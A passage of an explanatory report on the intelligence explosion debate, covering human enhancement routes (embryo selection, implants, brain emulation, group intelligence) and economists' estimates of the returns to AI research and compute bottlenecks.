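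This is a strong reply to Chollet. His claim that no individual can build a mind greater than itself does not apply to a population of millions, and he agrees that a civilisation might build one. A digital population could also pass on skills by copying them. For AI research, the "situation" that Chollet thinks intelligence needs consists largely of code, data and computers, and AI workers would have all of these.

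Jebari and Lundborg's argument still holds in part. Machines can acquire any techne that people have stored in books, code and software, and today's models have already learned much of it. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that organisations know many things that nobody has written down. AI would have to learn these on the job, perhaps separately in every firm, and firms may not want to share the data.

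Evans and colleagues already expect societies of agents, so they could accept most of the reply, but they would ask how such a society organises itself. They think agents will need institutions like a courtroom, which works because "judge" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. The agents would also need to differ from one another. If three independent reviewers each miss a certain error 10 percent of the time, all three will miss it only once in a thousand cases. Three copies of one model might all miss it in the same 10 percent of cases, and in that case a million copies would do no better. The arguments inside reasoning models suggest that a single model can produce some variety, but it is unclear how much.

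The reply is weakest against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A digital society could earn money and hire people to help, but it couldn't test a drug without patients or rebuild a factory without its owner's consent. Narayanan and Kapoor also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than accept the machine's move, but they expect few other kinds of work to be like that, because most work doesn't depend on superhuman speed. Research by millions of fast AI workers might be an exception, since the people in charge could read only a tiny part of the output.

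## Other routes to greater intelligence: brains, genes, implants and groups

If people can't keep up with a society of fast machines, one response is to make people more intelligent. In principle, this could also start an intelligence explosion. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, part of the reading-group guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one participant rewrote Good's argument, replacing the machine with an "ultraintelligent person" who improves people. Another replied that an ultraintelligent wasp might surpass every other wasp and still be unable to build a simple computer, let alone a greater intelligence.

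In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, described four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might merge with computers through very close interfaces, or biologists might improve the brain itself. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arose before 2005 or after 2030. He called the use of networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it a much easier route than AI, because the hardest problems are already solved in humans.

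Bostrom's 2014 list is similar but adds whole brain emulation, a working computer model of a particular brain. He thought the number of routes was a reason to be confident that one of them would succeed, though he expected most of them to lead to machine superintelligence in the end. A participant in the reading group objected that the routes aren't independent and that only digital minds have a realistic chance of going far beyond what exists now. Much depends on whether improvements along a route help produce further improvements. That in turn depends on the resources and time each round needs and where the gains run out.

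### Better conditions for brains

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Researchers have credited better nutrition, smaller families and less exposure to lead. One participant in the *SRG 4* discussion estimated that falling lead levels added perhaps 5 points to American teenagers' scores between the late 1970s and early 1990s. After that, so little lead remained in their blood that further reductions had little effect on scores.

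Gains of this kind level off because a society can remove each source of harm only once. The Flynn effect also seems to be ending in some countries, although the higher-scoring generations had the opportunity to raise the next one's scores further. This is only weak evidence against a biological version of the proportionality thesis, because people may have become better at taking tests without becoming equally better at research.

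### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each and use the DNA to choose which embryo to transfer to the womb. Clinics already do this to avoid diseases caused by a single faulty gene. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so to select for it, a clinic would have to add up the estimated effects into a "polygenic score" and choose the embryo with the highest score.

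Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this could achieve. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post on the paper, they simulated 10 million couples and assumed that the IQs of a couple's possible children have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half that of the population. The calculation comes down to:

expected gain = lead of the best embryo × spread among siblings × accuracy of the score

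The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If a standard deviation is 7.5 IQ points, selecting that embryo with a perfectly accurate score would gain about 11.5 points over a random choice.

Real scores are much less accurate. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay from The Infinitesimal, estimates that published scores can explain 4.9 percent of IQ variation within families, and that even the best possible score of this type could explain only 14 percent. The table gives the expected gain in IQ points under each assumption.

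| Embryos | Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions | Best possible score (14%) | Published score (4.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 12.9 | 7.6 |

The gains flatten quickly because the best embryo so far gets harder to beat. After ten embryos, the next one has about a 1 in 10 chance of being the best, and after 1,000 it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance, usually by a smaller margin. Even *How to Make Superbabies*, which argues for enhancement, puts the gain at 10.5 points from 100 embryos and 11.5 from 200, and concludes that parents would need a better technique.

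A genetic score is useful for choosing between embryos only if it can predict differences between siblings. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early studies picked up genes that were just more common in well-off families or ethnic groups, which doesn't help compare a couple's embryos because they all come from the same family. One company's newer score does better on siblings. It correlates at about 0.45 with general ability after a correction for unreliable tests, which would make the gain from choosing among ten embryos about seven IQ points, or six without the correction. But the company keeps its method secret, so outsiders can't verify the result.

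Few couples have ten healthy embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, puts the median at about five, and some of those are lost in storage, or fail to implant or develop. Allowing for such losses in two groups of real patients, Branwen estimated gains of 0.4 and 0.7 IQ points using the data available in 2016. For comparison, when a person retakes an IQ test after a month, the two scores differ by an average of 8 points.

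Companies now sell polygenic tests of embryos, but fertility clinics don't offer them as standard care, and professional societies have warned that they aren't ready, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a literature review. Nobody knows the long-term effects on children's health.

An odd result in British data also makes it hard to predict gains over several generations. Variants that seemed to raise a child's IQ directly tended to go with a lower IQ when only the parents carried them (a correlation of −0.59). The Infinitesimal suggests that an unknown distortion in the data is a more likely explanation than a real reversal. If the reversal were real, children of selected parents might lose some of the gain.

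Each round of embryo selection is cheap, adding perhaps a few thousand dollars to the cost of IVF, but the process is too slow to cause an explosion. A child from an embryo selected in 2026 would be ready to do research in about 2050, and only then could that child's extra ability help design the next improvement.

### Repeated selection and edited genomes

In 2009, Shulman proposed a way to avoid waiting for each generation to grow up. Technicians would select the best embryos, turn cells from them into sperm and eggs, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. Shulman and Bostrom expected the sperm and eggs to mature in six months or less, so ten generations might take about five years. They estimated that selecting one embryo in ten in each of those generations could add up to about 130 IQ points. Bostrom concluded that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average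 member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

This is the best case for the biological route, and it assumes that present humans are far from any biological limit. In a passage on organism.earth, Bostrom says we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Civilisation could begin as soon as one species was clever enough to start it. However, the figure of 130 points assumes that the effects of thousands of variants keep adding up in combinations that no living person has. IQ scores also rank people against one another, so an IQ of 230 has no clear meaning.

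Repeated selection remains a proposal. The main obstacle, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, is making sperm and eggs from stem cells. In 2025 researchers in Oregon made human eggs from skin cells and fertilised them, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Shulman and Bostrom warn of inbreeding unless the process starts with many donors. The children would also be less closely related to the parents who raised them. Branwen guessed in 2016 that the first such embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million, though many families could share the expense.

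Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. It isn't limited to variants the parents carry, so its potential gains are larger. In 2025 American doctors corrected a single mutation in a baby with a rare liver disease, using a treatment made for that patient. A large effect on intelligence would require hundreds of edits, and each edit risks damaging the DNA elsewhere. Scientists also don't know which variants to edit. Polygenic scores can use markers that tend to be inherited along with the variants that affect intelligence, but editing requires identifying the variants themselves. An executive of Herasight, which sells embryo tests, told SynBioBeta that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

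Faster cycles in the laboratory would still not give biology a fast feedback loop. Ten generations of embryos might take five years, but the first people to benefit would have to grow up and study before they could improve the method, and until then nobody could be sure that the selection had worked. *Biointelligence Explosion* describes a more radical future in which people enlarge their own brains as adults, free of the limit that the birth canal sets on skull size, and each enlargement makes further "recursive self-expansion" possible. That would remove the wait for a new generation, but it would require surgeons to add working tissue to an adult brain, which nobody knows how to do.

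### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface (BCI) records the activity of neurons, usually through electrodes in or on the brain. A computer program learns which patterns of activity go with which intentions, so when a paralysed person tries to move a hand, the program can move a cursor. Other interfaces send signals into the brain, for example to reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease.

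Vinge guessed in 1993 that a connection carrying even 100 bits a second would be of great use to people disabled by a stroke. Present implants help people at lower rates. In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first patient could control a cursor at about 8 bits a second. In 2023 implants that decode attempted speech reached 62 words a minute at Stanford and 78 in San Francisco, in people who could no longer speak clearly. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, or very roughly 40 bits a second.

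These results are remarkable for restoring a lost function, but a healthy person gains nothing from a device that is slower than speaking. Bostrom doubted that implants would lead to superintelligence, because surgery is risky, our eyes and ears are hard to compete with, and the brain probably has bottlenecks elsewhere. Vinge estimated that a connection to the optic nerve could carry about a million bits a second. A fast reader understands only a tiny fraction of that much information, so an implant that delivered text ten times as fast wouldn't help anyone understand it ten times as fast.

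*SRG 4*'s summary of Bostrom notes that each brain stores concepts in its own format, so an implant could not simply download knowledge from another person. Vinge suspected that an extra high-speed connection would work only if it were present while the brain was forming, and suggested experiments on animal embryos to test this.

The strongest argument for implants is that they would give people perfect memory, instant arithmetic and a closer partnership with AI. Someone with a phone already has most of the first two. People with implants could use their added intelligence to design better ones, as Yudkowsky imagined in 2007, but each new device needs animal tests, clinical trials and another operation. Neuralink took almost eight years from its founding to its first human patient. Its engineers can update the decoding software much faster, but that software only translates what the brain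 has already thought.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation starts with a scan. In the most detailed method, technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. This produces a wiring diagram, or connectome. Finally, programmers must turn the diagram into a simulation by giving each neuron and synapse rules for how it behaves.

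| Brain | Neurons | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Full wiring diagram in 1986 |
| Fruit fly larva | About 3,000 | Full wiring diagram in 2023 |
| Adult fruit fly | About 139,000 | Full wiring diagram and a simplified simulation in 2024 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex in 2025 |
| Human | About 86 billion | Small fragments of cortex |

Scanning and tracing have improved quickly, but simulations are much further behind. Scientists have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for 40 years and still can't simulate everything the worm does. A wiring diagram leaves out much of what matters, including how strong each synapse is, which chemicals alter its behaviour and how it changes with learning. The 2024 fruit fly simulation gave all its neurons the same simple electrical properties, but it still predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming.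 That is good evidence that wiring alone explains some behaviour, though the simulation didn't learn and wasn't a copy of a fly's mind.

Larger simulations exist, but they aren't emulations. In 2025 a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex of nearly 10 million neurons. They built it from general data about mouse brains, so it didn't model any particular mouse's brain.

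A human brain is also vastly larger than a fly's. AI traced the neurons for the adult fly's wiring diagram, but people still spent about 33 years of combined work correcting the errors. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 20 million years of work, so AI would have to do nearly all the correcting as well. Someone would also have to scan more than a million cubic millimetres of tissue.

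Emulation could eventually improve itself more effectively than any other route that starts from biology. The first successful emulation would be only as clever as the original person, but it could be run faster and copied. A thousand emulated neuroscientists could test changes on copies of themselves within days. They might be slow to find good changes, since a brain can be copied exactly without anyone understanding how it works. Bostrom thought emulation would probably succeed after enough gradual progress, and he considered the path to AI less clear. AI has since moved ahead of emulation, and it now does much of the work of mapping brains.

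### Groups, markets and people with AI

Groups can become more capable without changes to their members. *SRG 4* lists the improvements Bostrom had in mind, including better communication, incentives that reward useful work, less bureaucratic failure and better ways to combine what people know. Printing, money and the modern company all helped groups do this.

Prediction markets are one way to combine many people's knowledge without requiring them to meet or agree. People trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if a certain event happens. If a contract costs 60 cents, the traders as a whole treat the event as about 60 percent likely, and anyone who knows better can profit by correcting the price. These markets work poorly when few people trade or when nobody has relevant knowledge.

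Vinge thought the internet might reach the singularity before anything else on his list. In 1993 he wrote that computer systems would already have collapsed under their own complexity without the "group mind" of the online forums where administrators helped one another. He proposed software that would let a team act as a single "combination organism", partly by separating people's expertise from their egos. Bostrom considered it conceivable that the internet might one day become a unified mind. Since 1993, much faster networks have helped people share knowledge, but they have also spread errors and quarrels, and the internet has not become a unified mind.

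Larger groups also spend more of their time on coordination. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, while 100 people form 4,950. Managers can reduce this burden by dividing the work, but a new way of organising work may take years to spread. Even a group that gets better at inventing institutions still has to persuade others to adopt them.

Adding AI to the group changes this, because AI members can improve every few months. Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and for a while such teams did very well. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an open tournament that included grandmasters with computers of their own. The teams' advantage faded as chess programs improved. In the *SRG 4* discussion, one participant argued that people and AI together would always beat AI alone, because each would cover the other's weaknesses. Another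 replied that in that case most of the superintelligence would come from the AI. The chess results support the second view, but they may not apply to research.

### Which routes could compete

The table compares one complete round of each loop, from an improvement to the next improvement that it makes possible. The times are rough.

| Route | What a round requires | Time | What limits the gains |
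|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | IVF, a childhood and an education | 20 to 30 years | Few embryos and inaccurate scores |
| Repeated selection or editing | Laboratory work, then the same | 20 to 30 years | Unknown effects of extreme genomes |
| Implants | A new device, trials and surgery | Several years | The brain's own processing |
| Emulation, once it exists | A change to the software and tests | Days to months | Poor understanding of the brain |
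| Groups of people | A new tool or institution, and its adoption | Months to decades | Coordination |
| AI | A better program or newly trained model | Days to months | Research difficulty, compute and data |

A selected child needs 25 years to become a scientist. In that time, a company that built a 10 percent better AI system every six months would complete 50 rounds, enough for the hundredfold increase that Chalmers associated with superintelligence if the gains kept up. Even a gain of 130 IQ points in one human generation might come too late to matter, unless AI progress stalls or governments stop it. Only emulation and groups that include AI could match AI's pace. The first human emulation still looks much further away than AI that can do research, and the groups could keep up only by relying more and more on the AI.

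AI would probably speed up all the other routes. It already traces neurons and decodes speech from brain signals, and it could help find the genetic variants that affect intelligence. It would help least with the routes that take effect only after a child grows up.

### Why some people prefer the slower routes

Vinge hoped that intelligence amplification would be a safer path than AI, because people would take part in the change. An enhanced person would start with human feelings and loyalties, while the makers of an AI have to instil good values in it. A slow route would also give everyone time to notice mistakes. Emulation appeals to some people because a faithful copy of a kind person should be kind too.

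Vinge gave up this hope before he finished his essay. One of his reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals could create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also wrote that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be gentler than an enhanced human one. Emulation carries a further risk, because engineers who only partly understood the brain might use its methods to build a new kind of AI before anyone could copy a whole person. That AI would have no human character.

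Greater human intelligence might also make AI safer, or bring dangerous AI sooner. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), a post about Shulman and Bostrom's work, considers both possibilities. Smarter people might be wiser and more likely to build AI that serves human interests. But according to the post, building powerful AI is easier to divide among many researchers than making it safe, so adding many brilliant people might speed up AI development more than safety work.

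## Do gains from research outpace its growing difficulty?

The case for a software-driven explosion depends on whether the returns to research effort, *r*, are above 1. Economists were measuring how quickly research gets harder well before anyone applied the growth model to AI.

### Chips, crops and medicine

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

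growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If a field keeps advancing at 2 percent a year while its number of researchers doubles, each researcher contributes half as much as before. Bloom and colleagues looked for fields in which they could measure both progress and effort. They generally measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, so that a pay rise wouldn't count as extra research.

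The density of transistors on computer chips doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Research productivity in chips fell by about 7 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues also compared the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat with the amount of research on those crops, and found that research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year. It fell at a similar rate when they compared the years of life gained from falling death rates for cancer and heart disease with the amount of research on those diseases.

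Some agricultural economists reject this reading. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, accept that the number of researchers has risen considerably relative to productivity growth, but dispute that this is evidence that each researcher achieves less. The figures do leave room for doubt. For example, some farm research only protects existing yields against new pests, so it can be valuable without raising them.

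Even if Bloom and colleagues are right, falling research productivity doesn't rule out an explosion. Over 40 years, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled just over four times. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort, so *r* is about 5. A crop whose yield grows by 2 percent a year while research on it grows by 5 percent has an *r* of only 0.4. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in crops, yet *r* was more than ten times as high for chips.

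The difference between chips and the crop would be very large if progress also increased the number of researchers. If twice as many researchers always make twice as much progress, each doubling of chip density lowered research productivity by about 13 percent. If each doubling had also doubled the number of chip engineers, the next doubling would have come about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the crop's yield would cut research productivity by more than 80 percent, so even twice as many researchers would make progress at only about a third of the earlier pace.

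Better AI software, unlike better chips, could increase the number of researchers working to improve it, so it matters whether AI research is more like chip design or crop breeding.

### Estimating *r* for software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) collects methods for estimating *r* and applies them to several kinds of software. An estimate needs a record of progress, a record of effort and a method for fitting the growth equation to both.

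Progress in chess software is unusually well documented. Stockfish, a free chess program, has had frequent updates since 2013, and each version can match older ones with less computing. Erdil and colleagues used these versions to trace the program's efficiency over time. It rose with small ups and downs, then jumped in 2020, when the developers added neural networks.

Effort is harder to measure. A researcher could count the people who work on the best chess programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. The smaller group often grows much faster in a young field because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in effort means a lower estimate of *r*. Bloom and colleagues had the same trouble with lighting. They had a good record of its falling price, but they couldn't work out which research to count because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed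 to the fall.

The simplest way to fit the equation is to divide the average growth rate of progress by the average growth rate of effort. With a longer record, researchers can use regression, or look for the values of λ and β that make the observed ups, downs and jumps most probable. When there is little data, Erdil and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of plausible values and gives more weight to those that fit the record.

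They estimated an *r* of about 0.8 for computer chess, so research on chess programs would slow down even if the programs could do it themselves. Their estimates for other kinds of software were higher. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses 1.25 as a typical value from their work.

Erdil and colleagues also give a reason to distrust all such estimates. They often find that no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. Nobody believes that assumption, but if the data can't reject it, the estimate of *r* depends heavily on the growth equation being right.

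### Three estimates above 1

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured progress using published estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency. They measured effort by counting research papers, which they found by searching a public catalogue for labels such as "natural language processing" and "deep learning".

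Chan and colleagues' central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. They give a 90 percent probability that *r* for language models is between 1.07 and 3.21. The corresponding ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values below 1. If twice the effort always gives twice the pace, each doubling of software quality takes about three times as long as the last when *r* is 0.38, and about 60 percent as long when *r* is 3.21.

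These ranges understate the uncertainty because they don't include the possibility that the growth equation is wrong. The three estimates also rest on less data than their number might suggest. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each field, rather than a detailed record like the one for chess, so they had to assume that progress was constant.

Ho and Whitfill call their own high values of λ unrealistic. They hope that *r* is more reliable than λ or β alone, and there is some reason to think it is. The two average growth rates largely determine the ratio λ/β, so when the estimate of λ is too high, the estimate of β usually is too.

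### A shortcut through growth rates

Cunningham and colleagues apply the simplest method to AI companies, dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They count human researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI assistants for research as effort, and weight the growth of each by its share of research spending. Their reasoning is that a company trying to get the most from its budget will move money between inputs until an extra dollar achieves the same on any of them, so its spending shows how much each input contributes.

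In their figures, algorithmic efficiency triples each year. So do the number of researchers and the amount of experimental compute. The weights then make no difference, and the result is:

*r* = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

The natural logarithm, ln, turns a yearly factor into a continuous growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the compute used by AI assistants because nobody outside the companies knows how much there is, and it was probably small until recently. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so total research effort may now be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. If algorithmic efficiency isn't improving correspondingly faster, an estimate from current data would be lower.

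Ho and Whitfill made a similar calculation for OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They estimated that compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, and after some adjustments they gave compute a weight of about two thirds. As continuous growth rates, these figures give:

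*r* = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The two results are close, but they don't confirm each other. Whitfill worked on both papers, and both rely on the same older estimate that efficiency triples each year. With values so near 1, a small error in any input could change the prediction from slowing progress to an intelligence explosion.

### How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study that Ho led, and he now thinks it is too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Ho wrote in February 2026, reviews published estimates whose central values for language models range from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year. His own best guess is tenfold a year when all forms of training are included, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold.

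One method is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and draw a line through them. With only a few models at each level, this can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200 million times in a year.

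The other method fits a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho's 2024 study assumed that every company had equally good software at any given date, which is false. Whitfill argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine, or raise it substantially.

A direct comparison of two models suggests that efficiency has grown several-fold a year. One of OpenAI's small open models, gpt-oss-20b, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a standard test of general knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from that gap that efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year.

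The table shows how much the choice of figure affects Cunningham and colleagues' formula if research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | Ho's 2024 study | 1.0 |
| 6-fold | Main result of a 2025 study based on the ECI | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess in 2026 | 2.1 |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's range | 3.6 |

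Using the tenfold figure instead of threefold roughly doubles *r*. Epoch AI expects a "several-fold" increase in *r*, which seems too high unless effort also grew more slowly than assumed. But the tenfold figure partly reflects recent advances in training, so it may be wrong to compare it with effort in earlier years.

### Which way the errors run

**Growth in compute.** AI companies' computing power grew very quickly while their software improved, so some gains credited to researchers may have come from compute. That would make estimates of *r* too high for a period of fixed compute. Some methods help large models much more than small ones, so a company can appear to make steady software progress just by applying an old idea at a larger scale. Davidson lowered his estimate partly for this reason. Each new generation of hardware may also have given researchers new easy discoveries, an advantage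 they would lose if hardware stopped improving.

Ho and Whitfill also calculate what happens if AI multiplies the number of researchers while experimental compute stays the same. In the most common economic formula, extra labour can always make up for some of the missing compute, but only labour's share of research effort then contributes to the feedback loop. If that share is a third, *r* falls by two-thirds, from their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.6, well below 1.

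Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 1.2 already includes a correction of this kind, but theirs only halves *r*. Without it, their value would be 2.4, higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. So the two teams disagree about the returns to research as well as about compute.

**Papers as a measure of effort.** Counting only papers on language could bias the estimate of *r*, because it misses relevant work in other fields. Language models use residual connections, for example, which owe a lot to research on computer vision. The estimate is too low if the uncounted fields grew more slowly than research on language, and too high if they grew faster. Suppose efficiency triples each year while papers on language double, which gives an *r* of 1.6. If the relevant research as a whole grew by only 50 percent a year, the true *r* would be 2.7.

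Ho and Whitfill suspect that their calculation for OpenAI is too low because OpenAI benefits from university research, and universities have probably added staff and compute more slowly than AI companies. But they add that academic ideas may be less useful to companies, because many may not work at the scale of the largest models.

**Progress after the main training run.** Most estimates of *r* are too low because they leave out some or all of the gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models improved efficiency about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. If post-training tripled efficiency each year on top of a threefold gain from the main training run, efficiency would rise ninefold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of *r* would rise from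 1 to 2.

But the tests may overstate progress, because developers can train a model to do well on popular benchmarks without improving its research ability as much. Epoch AI expects the problem to be modest, since models apply some of what they learn to new tasks.

All the estimates for AI use training efficiency, although running efficiency matters more directly for the size of an automated staff. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which the price of running a language model at a given level of ability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Better hardware explains some of that drop, and competition may explain some too. Still, the drop suggests that running efficiency may be improving faster than training efficiency, which would make the existing estimates too low.

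Ho and Whitfill add that measuring how intelligent AI systems are, instead of how many a company can run, would probably show slower progress and so a lower *r*. The extra value of greater intelligence over more copies could offset this, but there is hardly any evidence on the size of either effect.

The growth equation may not hold for growth far beyond the historical record, because it has no limit on how much research people can do at the same time. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher would have to wait for experiments to finish.

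The economist Philip Trammell proposed a different equation in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), in which the current state of the technology limits how much extra researchers can contribute. A simple formula with this property is:

useful effort = 1 / (1/R + 1/B)

Here *R* is the number of researchers, and *B* is the largest amount of effort the field can use at one time. If *B* is 10,000, then 1,000 researchers do the work of about 900, and a million do the work of about 9,900. A thousandfold increase in researchers therefore raises useful effort only about 11-fold.

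Better software may raise the limit on useful effort, perhaps by making experiments quicker or opening up new lines of research. Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends partly on how fast the limit rises. Suppose the staff is so large that the limit determines how much effort is useful, and that the limit doubles only when software quality quadruples. Progress would then keep accelerating only if *r* were above 2, and none of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is above 2.

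Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that, in Trammell's model, past growth rates of software quality and research effort aren't enough to determine whether an explosion would follow, because the outcome also depends on another unknown quantity. Human research staffs may never have been large enough to reveal the limit on parallelization. Existing estimates therefore probably overstate how much a sudden increase in the number of researchers would achieve, even if they are right about *r*.

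Ho's faster pace of progress would raise Cunningham and colleagues' value of *r* from 1 to about 2.1, but Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute would then lower it to 0.7. Efficiency would have to improve more than 27-fold a year to keep *r* above 1 after that correction, which is within Ho's range but far above his best guess. People who expect a software-driven explosion therefore have to argue that researchers can do without extra compute more easily than this correction assumes, or that existing measures miss a lot of progress.

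After reviewing the evidence, Ho concluded in 2026 that a software explosion was less likely than he had thought. He still gave about a 15 percent chance to an extreme case in which software improves 100,000-fold in a year.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing records and would learn more from experiments. They propose giving research teams different amounts of compute at random and measuring how many software improvements each team finds. If teams with a quarter of the usual compute found nearly as many, that would support the case for an explosion, because millions of automated researchers could presumably also find improvements with little compute each. If the number of improvements fell by almost three quarters, even a vast number of automated researchers could do little with today's hardware.

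Another experiment would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If the best methods in small runs were reliably the best in large ones, a company could test many ideas with little compute. If the results changed with scale, it would need a large run to check each promising idea.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, and compare all four combinations. If most of the gains came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely. That conclusion would be much weaker if AI could make better data, for example by writing new practice problems and checking the answers.

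These experiments are expensive because testing whether a method works at the scale of the best models takes as much compute as training one, which only a few companies can afford. One reader on the EA Forum doubted that the experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research and suggested studying the tasks AI would have to take over and the obstacles to automating them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper tests, such as giving the research work to AI systems instead of people. A company could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both, though their answers would be informed guesses.

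Such tests would mainly show how much extra effort or compute speeds up research at one moment, not how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find, which is the other half of *r*. To measure that, researchers would need to follow the same kind of work for years, and AI companies hold the most useful records. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish the compute used to train their recent models and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI assistants. If efficiency kept growing faster than total research effort while compute grew slowly, that would be much better evidence for an *r* above 1 than anything now public. If companies had to multiply their automated staff many times over to keep efficiency growing at the same rate, that would be strong evidence for an *r* below 1.

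## Is AI research limited by computing power and data?

An AI company that automated its research would gain millions of researchers but no extra chips. Whether its software could then improve faster and faster depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Most of the new researchers would have useful work if they could learn more from each experiment by choosing and designing it better, but most would be waiting for chips if every promising idea needed its own large training run. Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute, which brought *r* below 1, assumed a case between these two.

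### Substitutes and complements

Economists describe the possibilities with a formula that combines two inputs into one quantity of research effort:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

*K* is experimental compute, *L* is research labour and γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. As in the models of weak links, σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows research effort when compute stays at 1 and both inputs have equal weight.

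| Research labour | σ = 2 (substitutes) | σ = 1 (middle case) | σ = 0.5 (complements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | 2.00 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the usual growth model and worked out when software progress would explode with compute held fixed. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies and *r* must exceed 1. If σ equals 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires new ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this requirement implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

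They use "explosion" to mean growth without limit, so a σ below 1 could still allow a large temporary burst. In the table's last column, research effort can at most double. The limit would be 16 times the starting effort if σ were 0.8, and 512 times if it were 0.9. A sceptic who wants to rule out a few very fast years therefore has to show that σ is well below 1.

### One set of records, two answers

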